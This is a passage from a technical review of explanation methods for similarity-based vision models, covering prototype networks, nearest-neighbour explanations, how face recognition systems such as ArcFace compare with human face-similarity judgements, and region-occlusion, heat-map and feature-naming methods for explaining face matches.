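Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025 on this type of model, and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. They describe several partial improvements. PIP-Net, for example, learns prototypes that fit human intuition better, but gives no description of what they mean. LucidPPN separates colour from the other visual properties but leaves shape and texture unexplained. They also report that retraining the same model often yields different prototypes.

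Work from 2026 doesn't overturn this conclusion. According to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), prototypes learned without concept labels may capture recurring visual patterns instead of human concepts. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that resemble the input more closely than those of earlier models, but it measures resemblance with two automatic measures of visual similarity, which it describes as imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

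The same paper also tests whether a model that learned only broad image categories retrieves prototypes from the same narrower category as the input. It did so 39.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the best earlier model. The paper gives the chance level as 1%, but the standard version of this dataset has five narrow categories in each broad one, so a model that found the right broad category and then chose at random would score 20%. Only the new model does better than that. About 60% of its prototypes still came from a different narrow category, and images in the same category do not necessarily look alike.

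### Nearest neighbours of an ordinary classifier

Researchers can also use examples to explain a classifier that has no prototypes. They search the training set for the images whose embeddings lie closest to the new image's, and show these to the reader. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes a case in which the new image and its neighbour are both red and round. The reader may think the colour matters when the model relied on the shape. Such a reader agrees with the model that the two images are similar, but will wrongly predict how it classifies a green ball.

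Nearest neighbours are also less closely connected to the answer than prototypes are. An ordinary classifier never compares the new image with its training images, and two classifiers that give identical answers can have different neighbours. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) describes the search for neighbours as a substitute for the real model, which is reasonable as long as the real model tends to put similar cases in the same class. The explanation then supports the answer with comparable cases but doesn't show how the classifier reached it.

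Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which people found similar examples more convincing than other explanations. But people also found explanations convincing for more than half of ProtoPNet's errors, so finding an explanation convincing is not evidence that they understood the model.

### Stating the respect in which two patches are similar

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, proposed to add the missing respect to ProtoPNet's explanations. They altered each photograph in five ways, changing its hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, and measured how far the similarity score fell. If g is the score for the original photograph and ĝ the score after one of these changes, the importance of that property is

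φ = g − ĝ.

If a match scores 4 at first, 3.9 after a change of hue and 1.5 after the texture is smoothed, then hue has an importance of 0.1 and texture 2.5. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over the training photographs,

Σ φ_k g_k / Σ g_k,

where k stands for a photograph. Photographs that match the prototype well count for more, because a change of hue says little about a head prototype if no head is in view.

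One prototype showed a patch of a green bird, the spotted catbird, and the model matched it with a patch of a different colour. The calculation gave high importance to texture, contrast and shape but not to hue, which suggests that the model was responding to the spots. A reader would probably have expected it to be responding to the green.

This repair turns "this looks like that" back into a concept-based explanation, and researchers can test "similar in texture" for match, use and transfer like any other label. It also corrects readers who credit the wrong property, as with the red, round things. But the list of properties is short and fixed. The method alters texture with a filter that removes fine noise, which would probably weaken compression marks too. It might therefore report the shortcut that Hoffmann and colleagues described as "texture", which a reader would take to mean something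 like feathers.

A vision-language model could describe the resemblance in richer terms, such as "a head with orange and blue colouring". Elhadri and colleagues point out that this would describe what the vision-language model detects in the pictures, which may not be what the classifier used. Altering the image and measuring the score avoids that problem.

### Training prototypes on people's judgements

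Another approach changes the prototypes instead of explaining them. Elhadri and colleagues describe two examples. In ProtoPDebug, people mark prototypes that show something irrelevant, such as the background, and further training discourages the model from learning them again. The R3 framework uses people's preferences to train a second model that scores prototypes, then uses these scores to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes.

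Both can remove prototypes that make no sense to people, but the remaining prototypes may still match the wrong regions. In ProtoTree, 90% of the prototypes are acceptable but only 35% of the matches are. To repair the matches, people would have to judge pairs of patches, and training would have to change the distances between them. Feedback can also reduce accuracy when the features that help the model don't fit human intuition, and people find it hard to judge a prototype that combines several concepts.

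### Showing contrasting pairs

A third option is to leave the model unchanged and use more examples to show the reader how it judges similarity. Hüllermeier notes that people struggle to interpret a degree of similarity on its own because they don't know how similar is similar enough. He suggests comparing one pair of examples with another. Suppose the manager of a scientific journal asks why a classifier rated it B instead of A. The explanation could present two other journals, one rated A and one rated B, whose main difference is that one publishes 100 more articles a year. If the manager's journal differs from a third, A-rated journal in the same way, the manager can see which difference mattered.

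Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022), in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, turned this idea into a method for explaining a similarity score. Given a pair x, it searches a dataset for pairs z_i that minimise

Σ (δ(z_i) − δ(x))² + λ₁ Σ G(z_i, x) − λ₂ Σ D(z_i, z_j),

where δ is the distance that the model assigns to the two members of a pair. The first term selects pairs that the model considers about as similar as the original pair. G is small if the members of a pair are related to each other in the same way as those of the original, and D is large if the selected pairs differ from one another. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

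Varied pairs help a reader rule out possible reasons for a model's judgment. If a model treats two patients as similar, the reason might be their illness or their income. If other pairs with the same illness had about the same score despite very different incomes, that would suggest income is not the reason. Ramamurthy and colleagues applied the method to sentences and tables of data, not images, but for the catbird, the pairs might show spotted patches in several colours, all with high scores, and a plain green patch with a low one.

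Contrasting pairs can convey a kind of similarity that has no name, which a list of five properties can't do. But the pairs depend on the examples available, and those drawn from a dataset in which every spotted bird is green can't separate spots from colour. Readers also have to generalise from a few pairs to new cases, and they will use their own sense of similarity to do it. To test whether the pairs have taught readers the model's sense of similarity, researchers can show them new pairs and ask which ones the model will score as similar.

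## How face recognition models judge similarity

A face recognition system uses similarity to determine whether two photographs show the same person. If the system ranks the similarity of faces differently than people do, an explanation that appeals to resemblance may mislead readers.

### From photographs to a verdict

In *Modeling naturalistic face processing in humans with deep convolutional neural networks*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe how InsightFace, a software package they call the industry standard, processes a photograph. A detection program first locates the face and five landmarks on it. The package then uses the landmarks to straighten and crop the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth end up in roughly the same places every time. Finally, a network called ArcFace turns the aligned picture into an embedding of 512 numbers.

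To compare two faces, the system takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the same measure researchers use to score models on the odd-one-out task. It reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. With the same network, two photographs with a similarity of 0.45 match at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) explain in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* that a bank might set a high threshold to prevent fraud. Someone searching a family photo collection might prefer a low one, because a false match there is only a nuisance.

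A face recognition model's embedding space is a *face space*, in which each face is a point and less similar faces are farther apart. Psychologists use the same term for how people perceive faces. The two spaces may be arranged differently, depending largely on how the network learned its own.

### What the training rewards

ArcFace learns from photographs labelled with the identity of the person they show. Jiankang Deng and his colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, gave each person in the training set a vector, just as an image classifier has a vector for each category. The embeddings and the vectors are scaled to length 1, so their product is the cosine of the angle between them. During training, ArcFace adds a margin m to the angle for the correct person:

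loss = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s cos θ_j)) ].

Here θ_y is the angle between the photograph and the vector of the person it shows, the sum runs over every other person j, and the constant s controls how strongly the probabilities respond to differences in angle.

Suppose the training set contains only Anna and Beth, and a photograph of Anna lies 40 degrees from Anna's vector and 60 degrees from Beth's. Without a margin, and with s = 20, the network gives Anna a probability of 0.995, so training has little to correct. A margin of 30 degrees makes the 40 degrees count as 70, and the probability drops to 0.04. Training then keeps moving the photograph towards Anna's vector and away from Beth's until the angles differ by comfortably more than 30 degrees.

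The training loss rewards tight clusters, one for each person, with gaps between them. It does not depend on how alike two people look. If the vector for a woman's photograph is 60 degrees from her sister's vector, the penalty is the same as if it were 60 degrees from an elderly man's.

The labels can't supply this missing information. A collection with ten photographs of each of 1,000 people contains about 50 million pairs. Only 45,000 pairs show the same person, and the labels describe the other 99.9% as different people. They don't distinguish two people who could pass for twins from two who have little in common. Kumagai, Wöhler and colleagues (2025), in *PerFace*, point out that such training treats all different people as dissimilar, including lookalikes. Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, also criticise face benchmarks for relying on yes-or-no labels.

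The network can't place all strangers equally far apart, however. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 513 points can be at equal distances from one another, and VGGFace2, a common training set, contains 8,631 people. Lookalikes may end up close together, because similar pictures tend to produce similar embeddings unless training separates them. But the labels don't require this, and different networks can arrange faces differently. When Guo, Ma and colleagues compared three networks trained to identify faces, the distances between faces correlated between networks at more than 0.7 in the middle layers, but only at 0.35 to 0.66 in the final layers. The networks also had different architectures, which may partly explain the differences.

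### Equal accuracy with a different order

A model can be as accurate as people even if it ranks pairs of faces differently by similarity, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each pair falls. In the following invented example, people treat a pair as the same person if its similarity is above 6.5, and the model does so if the similarity is above 0.4.

| Pair | Similarity to people, from 0 to 10 | Cosine similarity in the model |
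|---|---|---|
| Same person, same day | 9 | 0.80 |
| Same person, ten years apart | 7 | 0.60 |
| Two sisters | 6 | 0.05 |
| Two unrelated women of the same age | 4 | 0.10 |
| A young woman and an old man | 1 | 0.15 |

Both get all five pairs right, but the model ranks the three pairs of different people in the opposite order, with the sisters as the least alike. The rank correlation over all five pairs is still 0.6 because the two same-person pairs come first in both rankings. A test that mixes same-person and different-person pairs can therefore overstate how closely a model matches human judgments of how alike different people look.

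A system can also rank pairs of faces well by similarity when its accuracy is poor. One of the six commercial systems that Hancock and colleagues tested in 2019 recognised only 35% of the matching pairs in one test. Across all the tests, however, its scores separated matching from non-matching pairs almost perfectly, so a lower threshold would have corrected most of its errors.

### Changes of apparent sex and race

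Hancock and colleagues compared the six systems with people on four tests designed to be difficult for humans. In one, 80 people judged pairs of photographs of male models, who can look very different from one photo shoot to the next. Across the tests, people got around 70% of the pairs right, while the best system made six errors in 700 trials.

The researchers then altered photographs of 302 people to change their apparent sex or race. To make a man look female, they calculated the difference in shape and colour between an average male face and an average female face, and added it to his photograph. They paired each altered picture with a different, unaltered photograph of the same person. The table shows how often each system still matched the two photographs.

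| Alteration | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 | System 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man made to look female | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 98.8% | 42.9% | 99.4% |
| Woman made to look male | 99.2% | 88.6% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 30.3% | 97.0% |
| Man made to look Black | 76.4% | 19.4% | 55.8% | 31.1% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Woman made to look Black | 43.9% | 6.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% | 0% | 18.3% |

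People would probably reject most of these pairs at once. Hancock and colleagues base this on earlier research into how people perceive sex and race, since only the systems judged the altered pictures. System 5 seems the most human-like, but this is probably due to its threshold, since it also missed many genuine matches. The figures for women made to look Black are also hard to interpret. A commercial classifier labelled 105 of the 132 women as male after they were altered, so the alteration had changed more than their apparent race.

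The systems that accepted the most genuine matches also tended to accept the most altered faces. Hancock and colleagues suggest that networks that are good at ignoring irrelevant variation also ignore some variation that people find striking. A lenient threshold would produce the same pattern, but it can't fully explain System 1's results, because System 1 also rejected at least 95% of the non-matching pairs in every test. Accepting an altered face as a match also isn't clearly a mistake, because the underlying face is the same.

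A network can encode a person's sex even if sex has little effect on the distances it computes between faces. Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that the final layer of a network trained to identify people also encodes their sex and race. The concept "male" could therefore correspond very closely to a direction in the embedding space and still explain little about why the network matched two photographs.

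People and systems agreed somewhat about which pairs were difficult. The rank correlation between a system's similarity scores and the share of people who judged each pair correctly averaged 0.41 for photographs of the same person and 0.27 for photographs of different people. The systems agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.57. A correlation of about 0.4 is similar to what one would expect between people's results on two different face tests. The true agreement between people and systems may be somewhat higher, because few people judged some of the pairs. In a test with photographs of women with and without make-up, only about eight people judged each pair.

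### How alike different people look

The difficulty of a face pair is only indirect evidence of how similar the faces look. In *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance* (2022), Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues asked people to judge similarity directly. They generated 232 pairs of faces with the Basel Face Model, a statistical model based on three-dimensional scans of 200 adults. Twenty-six people arranged the pairs on a large touchscreen, from identical at the bottom to maximally different at the top. The participants also drew a line below which the two faces in a pair looked like the same person.

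The participants' arrangements correlated with one another at 0.80 on average, and several of the 16 models came close to the highest score that this level of agreement allowed. A network trained to identify faces did best, but on a second set of faces it was not significantly better than networks trained on objects or than a simple summary of patterns in the image. This result provides little evidence that the face network relies on the same features as people.

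The design also made high scores easier to get. All the faces looked straight ahead under the same lighting, and the pairs ranged from identical faces to opposite extremes of the generator's space. Almost any reasonable measure will order many of those pairs correctly, just as the striped deckchair helped the invented model earlier. Jozwik and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models might fail when viewpoint or lighting changes.

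People distinguished best between pairs of faces that were moderately far apart in the generator's space, and less well between pairs that were very close or very distant. They switched from judging two faces to be the same person to judging them to be different people near the distance beyond which their similarity judgements changed little. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that people may treat everyone who is clearly a different person as about equally different. If so, there is little human ranking of very dissimilar strangers to compare with a model's, and the most informative comparisons involve strangers who look fairly alike.

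Guo, Ma and colleagues used more natural material, 707 four-second videos of unfamiliar people. Online workers arranged 58 or 59 of them at a time so that similar faces lay close together. They grouped the faces mainly by apparent gender, then by age and ethnicity. Expression had little influence and head direction had none. The later middle layers of the face networks grouped the faces by similar attributes, and their correlations with the workers' arrangements were close to the highest possible given how consistent the workers were.

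The best layers of the face and object networks together accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the distances between faces in people's arrangements, while the final layers accounted for only 5.4%, most of it from the object networks. This fits the results with altered faces, since a system that compares final embeddings will be less sensitive to apparent sex than its own middle layers are.

In another experiment, people rated similarity by individual characteristics instead of broad categories. These ratings correlated only very weakly with the networks' distances, so the networks captured the categories people use much better than the differences people see between individuals. However, the arrangement task may exaggerate the importance of categories, because asking someone to sort about 60 varied faces encourages them to start by separating men from women or young from old.

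Kumagai and colleagues removed some of these differences. They used face-swapping software to put three people's features into the same portrait, so the pictures had the same hairstyle and skin tone. Participants then chose which of two pictures looked more like the third. The evaluation included only triplets on which all three judges agreed, and random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

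| Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| VGG Face | 75.0% |
| FaceNet | 71.5% |
| ArcFace | 70.1% |
| OpenFace | 66.0% |
| DeepID | 60.4% |
| GhostFaceNets | 60.4% |
| BlendFace | 57.6% |

ArcFace's agreement with people was therefore about 40% of the way from chance to perfect, on triplets that people found clear. All the scores are multiples of 1/144, which suggests that the test had 144 triplets. With so few, each score could be off by seven or eight percentage points, so the order of the top three networks is unreliable. The swapped pictures also contain artefacts that were not in these networks' training data. But people's choices were predictable from the pictures, since a version of ArcFace trained further on such choices agreed with them 86% of the time on new faces.

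### Recent tests with more varied faces

Some of the human preference for shape also appears in the final layer of a face network. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, generated faces that differed from a target in either shape or texture, and asked which of two looked more like the target. When all the faces looked straight ahead, people preferred shape in 70.1% of trials and the network in 60.4%. When the compared faces were seen from a different viewpoint than the target, people preferred shape in 60.1% of trials and the network in 58.3%.

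The human and network preferences correlated at 0.51 for the first viewpoint condition and 0.46 for the second, so each accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The conference abstract reporting these results doesn't give the number of participants or how well they agreed with one another, so the gap between people and the network may be smaller than it looks. Still, the results count against the idea that the final embedding doesn't reflect what people look at.

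The largest of these studies is Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. In it, 864 people ranked sets of six face pairs by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The researchers compared these rankings with six networks that had the same architecture but different training. Two learned to identify people, one from real photographs and one from generated faces. Two learned to reconstruct pictures of faces, one learned to recognise objects, and one learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting used to generate a face.

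Half of the face sets were random samples. For the other half, the researchers adjusted the faces until the networks disagreed about them as much as possible. This makes it easier to tell which network is most human-like, but the resulting scores don't represent performance on ordinary faces.

The study measured agreement with rank correlations and converted each correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

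The table shows how far the networks fell below the human ceiling, an estimate of how well other people's average ranking predicts one person's. A network with a gap of zero would predict people's rankings as well as other people did.

| Faces | Selection | Gap for the network trained to identify people in real photographs | Smallest gap for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, facing forward | random | 0.15 | 0.14 |
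| Generated, facing forward | chosen for disagreement | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Generated, two viewpoints | random | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Generated, two viewpoints | chosen for disagreement | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Photorealistic | random | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Photorealistic | chosen for disagreement | 0.57 | 0.52 |

If the ceiling were a correlation of 0.70, gaps of 0.15, 0.42 and 0.60 would correspond to correlations of about 0.62, 0.42 and 0.26. These conversions are only a rough guide, because the study averages z over rankings of six pairs, and a single perfect ranking has a very large z.

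The small gap for random forward-facing faces is consistent with the high scores in the 2022 study, while the larger gaps show how much those scores depended on simple pictures. The network trained on real photographs did worst of all six on random faces seen from two viewpoints but best on random photorealistic faces. Part of its difficulty with viewpoint may come from the faces being generated, since the network trained to identify such faces did much better on them.

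Identity labels can't fully explain why the models diverge from people. Over all the conditions, the network trained to recognise objects matched human similarity judgments about as well as the one trained to identify people in real photographs, and neither reached the ceiling. Neither identity labels nor labels for objects such as dogs and chairs specify how similar two strangers look. Both networks used an ordinary classification loss without ArcFace's margin, so the study doesn't show how much difference the margin makes.

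For each network, Guo, Schütt and colleagues used the layer that best predicted other participants' rankings, whereas a deployed system compares final embeddings. On photorealistic faces, late layers predicted people's rankings best in the two most successful networks, so the difference between the best layer and the final embedding may be small there, but it was large in the 2023 video study.

How much face recognition models differ from people depends on the task. The best systems are at least as accurate as people at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and they partly agree with people about which pairs are hard. Similarity judgements differ only slightly for forward-facing generated faces in uniform lighting, but they differ substantially for realistic faces, for changes of viewpoint, and when apparent sex or race changes but the underlying face doesn't. Among strangers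 with the same hair and skin tone, ArcFace's distances predict people's choices better than chance, but they are wrong about three times in ten even when the judges are unanimous.

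## Explaining a face match by facial features

An explanation of a face match has to show why this pair of photographs scored above the threshold. Part of the answer is always where someone set the threshold, and the rest depends on who is asking. *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) describes how forensic examiners compare the shapes of facial parts, measure landmarks, and look for scars, marks and blemishes. An examiner who receives a list of candidates from a system will want to know whether it relied on any of these. An auditor cares more about what the system relies on across thousands of pairs, and a person it has wrongly matched needs a reason they can contest.

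In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI. Two of them are that an explanation should be understandable to its intended audience and should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. "The noses look alike" is understandable to examiners, auditors and suspects, but it is accurate only if the noses affected the score. In this report's terms, accuracy requires both match and use. Transfer requires more than understanding, because a reader can understand the sentence and still predict the wrong result for the next pair.

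### Heat maps and the inpainting game

A heat map highlights the parts of a photograph that contributed most to a system's output. For a single pair of faces, this often isn't very informative. Williford and colleagues report that such maps nearly always highlight the nose and the area around the eyes, so the map for one match looks much like the map for another. They therefore asked why a photograph matches one person rather than another. If p is the embedding of the photograph, m that of the matching person and n that of the other person, their methods look for the parts of the photograph that most affect

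|p − m|² − |p − n|²,

which falls as the photograph moves closer to the match and further from the other person.

To test the maps, Williford and colleagues needed cases in which they knew the right answer. They took 561 photographs of 95 people, removed one region at a time, such as the nose or eyebrows, and had a program fill the gap with a plausible substitute. Each resulting lookalike differs from the original only in that region, so if a network treats the two as different people, that region must be the reason. For this test, which they called the *inpainting game*, they built 3,648 triplets, each with a photograph, a match and a lookalike.

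In the game, a method ranks the photograph's pixels by importance. The researchers replace the top-ranked pixels with those from a version with the same region altered, and check whether the network, a ResNet-101, now identifies the face as the lookalike. Replacing a pixel outside the region leaves the photograph unchanged but counts as a false alarm. The table shows how often five methods changed the identity when they had wrongly marked 1% or 5% of the unaltered pixels.

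| Method | All regions, 1% | All regions, 5% | Eyebrows, 1% | Eyebrows, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 98.1% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 6.5% | 94.2% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7% | 58.2% | 6.6% | 64.2% |
| Mean EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% | 1.0% | 78.1% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 54.3% |

DISE hides two small patches of the photograph at a time and records how the comparison changes. The other four methods trace activity backwards through the network to the pixels. Williford and colleagues introduced both DISE and subtree EBP, which differ in their results for eyebrows. Subtree EBP can't separate the eyebrows from the eyes, because it can locate things only as finely as the network represents them. A reader who saw its map would probably think the eyes had changed when only the eyebrows had.

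The game is a good test of which features the network uses, because a method succeeds only by changing the network's decision. However, it covers a favourable set of cases. A triplet counted only if the network could distinguish the original from the lookalike, and for ResNet-101 only 543 of the 3,648 triplets qualified. According to Williford and colleagues, most of the altered faces were not different enough for the network to classify them as a different person. The game therefore tests the maps mainly where a single region decides the identity, which is where an explanation like "because of the nose" is most likely to be true.

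A heat map also contains no words, so readers who see a highlighted nose have to decide for themselves whether its width, shape or skin texture mattered. The game doesn't test their answer, which means that match and transfer remain open questions.

Williford and colleagues also inspected maps for ordinary photographs and found no evidence that the networks used scars, moles or other marks. Almost none of the highlighted area lay on the outline of the head. If the networks don't rely on these features, an explanation in the examiner's terms would often be wrong about how the system works. But the method can't separate eyebrows from eyes and might also miss a mole, so the maps are weak evidence that the networks ignore such details.

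### Covering named regions

Another approach starts with the words. Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, used a landmark program to divide each photograph into 13 named regions, such as the right eye and the left cheek, with the background as one of them. They then covered the same region in both photographs and compared the scores. If S is the original score and S_n is the score with region n covered, the effect of the region is

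Δ_n = S − S_n.

If the score drops, they call the region similar in the two faces. If it rises, they call it dissimilar.

The researchers name the facial features, and the numbers come from the recogniser's scores. A name such as "right eye" fits the covered area almost by definition, and each number measures how covering that area changes the score, so the method directly tests whether the recogniser uses the area. It is less secure to infer from a drop in the score that the covered features are "similar", because a black cover gives both faces an identical black patch, which could raise the score even if the hidden regions were alike. Doh and colleagues found that black and white covers gave much the same results, but white covers also give both faces an identical patch.

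Doh and colleagues also tested the method by pasting part of one face onto the other. The pasted regions generally changed from dissimilar to similar, and the score rose. Some regions outside the patch also changed, such as the right eye in one pair and the left cheek in another, partly because some patches overlapped neighbouring regions. They also suggest that the networks process faces as wholes, so changing one part can alter the effect of another.

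### An invented match that depends on two regions

An invented example shows how such dependence can make an explanation misleading. A pair of photographs scores 0.42, and the threshold is 0.40.

| Covered in both photographs | Score | Drop | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 | – | yes |
| Eyes | 0.37 | 0.05 | no |
| Mouth | 0.41 | 0.01 | yes |
| Eyes and mouth | 0.27 | 0.15 | no |

"Because of the eyes" is an incomplete explanation of the match, even though covering the eyes undoes it and covering the mouth doesn't. The two separate drops add up to 0.06, which would leave a score of 0.36 with both regions covered. The actual drop is 0.15, and the extra 0.09 can't be attributed to either region alone. Once the eyes are covered, covering the mouth lowers the score by 0.10 instead of 0.01. A reader told only about the eyes would wrongly expect the mouth to make little difference when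 both people wear dark glasses.

The explanation also depends on the threshold. At 0.35, the pair would still match with either region covered, but not with both covered. A method that covers one region at a time would then find no region necessary for the match.

The scores also show that the eyes and mouth partly stand in for each other, since the score stays fairly high as long as one of them is visible. This could happen if both showed the same thing, such as the person's age. If a model instead measured the distance from the eyes to the mouth, covering either region would remove the whole measurement. The score might then fall to 0.32 whether the eyes, the mouth, or both were covered. The separate drops would add up to 0.20, more than the joint drop of 0.10. "The eyes and the mouth" would be an equally natural summary of both models, although they would respond differently to new photographs.

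One way to divide the joint drop between the eyes and the mouth is to average each region's effect over the two possible orders of covering. The eyes get (0.05 + 0.14)/2 = 0.095 and the mouth gets (0.01 + 0.10)/2 = 0.055, which add up to the joint drop of 0.15. These averages are called Shapley values, and Doh and colleagues estimated them with KernelSHAP to rank the regions by their general importance to a network. Shapley values give the correct total but worse predictions for single regions. Subtracting 0.055 from 0.42 gives 0.365, so a reader would expect the match to fail with the mouth covered, but the actual score is 0.41.

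The words "eyes" and "mouth" name the right parts of the picture, but it is a mistake to give each part its own fixed share of the score. A sentence such as "either the eyes or the mouth is nearly enough" would describe the invented model better. With more regions, though, a complete description soon becomes unreadable. Thirteen regions form 78 pairs and 8,192 possible sets, and thirty form 435 pairs and more than a billion sets.

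Doh and colleagues partly address this with a second procedure. It covers the region with the largest effect, then finds which remaining region has the largest effect with the first still covered, and repeats. They average the resulting map with the one from covering single regions. This can reveal some combinations, but it covers the regions in only one of many possible orders. In the invented example, it would cover the eyes first, so it would never measure their effect with the mouth already covered.

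### Text written from a table of regions

A later version of the method adds explanations in sentences. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) divided the face into as many as 30 regions, used the recogniser's scores to calculate a value for each, and gave the table of values to a language model to describe. The language model was separate from the recogniser and had no access to its internal workings or the photographs.

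To get each value, the method also multiplies the drop in the score by a weight based on how important the region is to the recogniser in general. With 30 regions, the most important has a weight of 30 and the least important a weight of 1. A drop of 0.01 for the most important region would therefore count for more (0.30) than a drop of 0.20 for the least important (0.20). A further weight favours small regions. Weighting by general importance may suit an auditor who wants to know what usually matters to the system, but it could give the wrong answer to someone who asks about a particular match.

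The study shows the table and the texts for one pair with a similarity of 64%. Six of the ten regions in the table have negative values, which stand for dissimilarity, and four have positive ones. The ten values add up to −0.0095, so the table seems to describe two faces that are slightly more different than alike. One participant in the user study said they couldn't see where the 64% came from. The weighted values don't explain it, because they don't add up to the score.

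Three small language models described this table, and all made mistakes. CodeLlama listed the eyes, the right cheek and other regions as differences, then called the same regions similarities in the next sentence. Beagle14 mislabeled three of the five regions it named. Zephyr described nine regions and mislabeled only the forehead. Yet Beagle14's text was the most popular. About 43% of participants with a technical background and 44% of the others preferred it, while about 24% of each group preferred Zephyr's.

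These models had only about seven billion parameters, and a larger model, or even a fixed template, could probably copy ten values correctly. The preferences are harder to dismiss. Participants judged only a few examples and may have responded to layout and style, but they evidently didn't choose the most accurate text.

The user study mainly measured how much people liked the explanations. Doh and colleagues surveyed 61 people recruited through social media and university mailing lists. About three quarters found the explanations clear, and 78% preferred the named regions, while 12% preferred a conventional heat map. One person who chose the heat map objected to translating the system's methods into friendlier terms if this made the explanation less accurate. That objection describes the conflict between NIST's two requirements, and the survey's questions about clarity and preference address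 only one of them.

To test whether an explanation transfers to new cases, researchers could show people the explanation of a match, then alter the photographs and ask whether the new pair would still match. The survey didn't ask participants to predict this. Doh and colleagues separately tested whether the model uses the facial regions, with 750 images and 350 pairs of photographs. They covered the regions one after another, from the most important to the least. For every ranking method they tried, the output changed faster at some point than it did when the regions were covered in random order. This supports the general ranking of regions, but not the sentences about a particular pair.

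### Named features inside the embedding

Covering parts of a photograph doesn't show how the recogniser represents them. In 2025, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues presented *FaceMINT*, a software library for examining the inside of face recognition models. It uses sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal numbers into features. The library can find photographs that strongly activate a feature or generate an image that does, but a person still has to name the feature by looking at these pictures.

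In 2026, Todorov, Rot and colleagues automated the naming in *SCOUT*. A user enters a description, such as "bald", and CLIP, a model trained on images and text, finds the 1,024 photographs that fit it best and the 1,024 that fit it worst. For each feature n, SCOUT then calculates

S_n = r⁺ − r⁻,

where r⁺ is the share of the first group in which the feature is active and r⁻ is the share of the second. It also collects the 10,000 photographs that activate the feature most strongly, each of a different person. The feature keeps the name only if CLIP considers it correct for at least 80% of them.

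The patterns therefore come from the recogniser's embedding, but the names come from users and CLIP. For "bald", SCOUT found a feature in each of four recognisers with an S_n between 0.57 and 0.79, and at least 92% of the top photographs fitted the name. It also found features for less obvious descriptions, such as "forehead dot" and "singing". The procedure tests whether a name matches a feature, but the test depends on CLIP's accuracy, and the second check covers only the top photographs. In one recogniser, the feature for "smiling" passed that check with 84% of photographs fitting the name, although its S_n was only 0.25. The feature must have been inactive in many of the smiling faces or active in many of the faces that were not smiling.

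SCOUT then changes the embedding and checks the result. If x is an embedding of length 1 and d is the direction of a feature, also scaled to length 1, the edited embedding is

x′ = (x + αd) / |x + αd|,

where α sets the strength of the edit. A separate program turns x′ back into a picture of a face, and CLIP judges the picture using descriptions that played no part in finding the feature. Stronger edits along the "bald" direction made the faces look balder to CLIP with all four recognisers. This is better evidence for the name than the top photographs alone.

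The edits had little effect on matching. Todorov and colleagues tested every feature by applying a strong edit (α = 1) to one embedding in each pair. They kept the match threshold at the level where 1% of pairs of strangers would match before editing. In the recogniser with the largest change, editing the worst feature raised the share of missed matches from 0.23% to 0.73%. This is a success for them, since they want to edit a face's appearance without changing its identity. But it also shows that naming a feature correctly is not evidence that the feature explains a match.

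It doesn't follow that the features never matter. The test counted only missed matches, so it can't show whether an edit would make two strangers match. Most photographs of the same person also probably score well above the threshold, and a pair close to it is more sensitive. If d is perpendicular to both embeddings, the edit changes a score s to

s / √(1 + α²).

A score of 0.42 becomes 0.39 when α = 0.4, which would undo the match in the invented example. But any perpendicular direction would have the same effect, even a meaningless one. To show that baldness contributed to a match, researchers would have to compare the edit with edits in random directions.

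They could also calculate a feature's contribution without any editing. When both embeddings have length 1, the score is the product x · y. If an autoencoder rebuilds x as a sum of features z_k d_k plus a constant b, the score is approximately

b · y + Σ z_k (d_k · y),

with one term for each feature. The approximation is a problem for SCOUT, which activates about 32 features per face and whose rebuilt embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals. According to Todorov and colleagues, FaceMINT's larger autoencoders reach almost exactly 1, but they activate 200 to 400 features per face. The shorter list leaves out part of what produced the score, and the longer one is too long for most people to read.

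### Descriptions by vision-language models

A vision-language model can compare two faces and describe them in one step. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, gave four such models 200,000 pairs of photographs and asked for a similarity score from 0 to 1 and a written justification. Although the same model produces both, the justification may not describe how the model arrived at the score. In the paper's sample answer, the score comes first. Since these models write their answers from beginning to end, the justification can't have helped to produce the score.

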